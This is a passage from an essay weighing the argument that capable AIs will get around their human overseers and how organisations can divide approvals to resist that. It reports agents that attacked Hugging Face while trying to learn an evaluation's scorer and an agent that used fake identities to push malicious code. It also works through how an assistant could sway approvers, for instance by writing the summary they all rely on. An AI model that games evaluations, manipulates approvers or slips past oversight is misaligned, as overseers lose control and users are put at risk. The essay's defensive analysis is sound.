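1. An AI that predicts well in many areas does so with general methods, such as noticing anomalies and testing explanations, not with a list of separate facts.
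2. Facts about the world leave traces in many places, so those methods will tend to expose a false belief.
3. An AI that achieves goals in many areas also relies on general methods, such as spotting obstacles and finding ways past them.
4. Human overseers are sometimes obstacles, and doing something they would disapprove of is often an effective way to reach a goal.
5. Training an AI not to use this fact is like training it to believe a falsehood, and the training will fail as the AI becomes more capable.

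To illustrate the part about beliefs, they suggest that developers might convince an immature AI that the Earth is flat by training it on the right texts, but a more capable one could discover the truth from shadows, planetary orbits or the way distant ships look on the horizon. For goals, they describe an AI that saves merchants money by cutting an unnecessary middleman out of a delivery network. They think the same abilities would let it notice when overseers were slowing it down and find a way around them.

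The claim that facts leave traces everywhere is convincing for the shape of the Earth, but not for every fact. If the manager rolls a die to pick which build to inspect, an AI can't deduce her choice in advance from other evidence. Her motives leave more traces, but even a complete record of her behaviour is consistent with opposite explanations of why she acted. A capable AI could therefore be wrong about her choices and motives even if it is very hard to fool about physics.

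The comparison between beliefs and goals is easier to dispute. Goals differ from beliefs because evidence can't show that a goal is false. If an AI sees a shortcut and doesn't take it because it wants to stay within its instructions, it hasn't made a mistake that more intelligence would correct, unless its real goal is something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training would produce only a shallow reluctance, which the AI's general problem-solving abilities would eventually overcome. They may be right about current training methods, but that depends on what training does to an AI's goals, which the flat-Earth comparison can't show. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't show that AIs will have strange goals, a claim they defend separately. They also think a civilisation that understood minds deeply could build a capable AI with one stubborn false belief, but that people using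 anything like today's tools probably couldn't.

The AI in the delivery example finds the unnecessary middleman by studying the network. It could find a gap in an approval process the same way, without knowing what motivates the people involved.

### What happened in 2026

Two investigations published in August 2026 describe AI agents that went beyond what their developers or testers had authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, and that they held a false belief about it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that used false identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

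Neither report shows an AI inferring anyone's motives from hypocrisy. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators in the OpenAI case, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That case partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the agents looked for facts about how they would be judged in the evaluation, but they got an important fact wrong.

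The other case shows an AI trying to manipulate a real person, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI also can't yet say how much the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### One person or an organisation

An assistant that knew the manager signs because she fears the chief executive would still need a way to influence her and enough time to use it. If an engineer must also upload the release, the assistant needs the engineer's cooperation too, and knowing about the manager's fear doesn't help it get that.

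Organisations often divide decisions in this way on purpose. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the AISI incident led cybersecurity specialists to warn about approval processes that rely on one person's judgment. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of getting any one person to approve an unsafe release. If three people must all approve it, and their decisions are independent, its chance falls to 0.8³, or about 51%. If any one of the three can approve it alone, its chance rises to 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Adding people therefore helps only if each of them can stop the release.

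Their decisions also have to be reasonably independent. If all three rely on the same summary, and the assistant wrote it, one misleading sentence could persuade them all, and the chance of that could stay close to 80%. Choosing people with different motives may not be enough, since in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the AI was more persuasive than humans with almost every group of participants. Giving the approvers different sources of information would help more. For example, one could read the engineers' original findings while another tested the release herself.

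An organisation can also use rules that don't depend on anyone's motives. If the release system blocks every build with an open serious finding, the assistant gains nothing by knowing that the manager is afraid of her boss, unless she can override the block. Like random inspections, such a rule can work even if the assistant knows all about it. But someone still has to decide which findings are serious, and that person's judgment becomes the weak point.

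Extra checks take time, and nobody can review everything. *The Oversight Game* is about when to use human oversight if the amount is limited. In the off-switch example, if each question takes up manager time worth 0.1, asking is worthwhile only if her error rate is below 30%, instead of 40%. Using three reviewers would take more time, so a company might reserve them for releases that could do serious harm.

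Dividing decisions also makes instructions harder to interpret. The off-switch game has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effect of adding a second for future work. If the manager tells the assistant to hold a release and the sales director says to send it out, the assistant can't treat both orders as evidence about one person's goals. It needs to know who has the authority to decide, and it can't learn that just by understanding their motives better.
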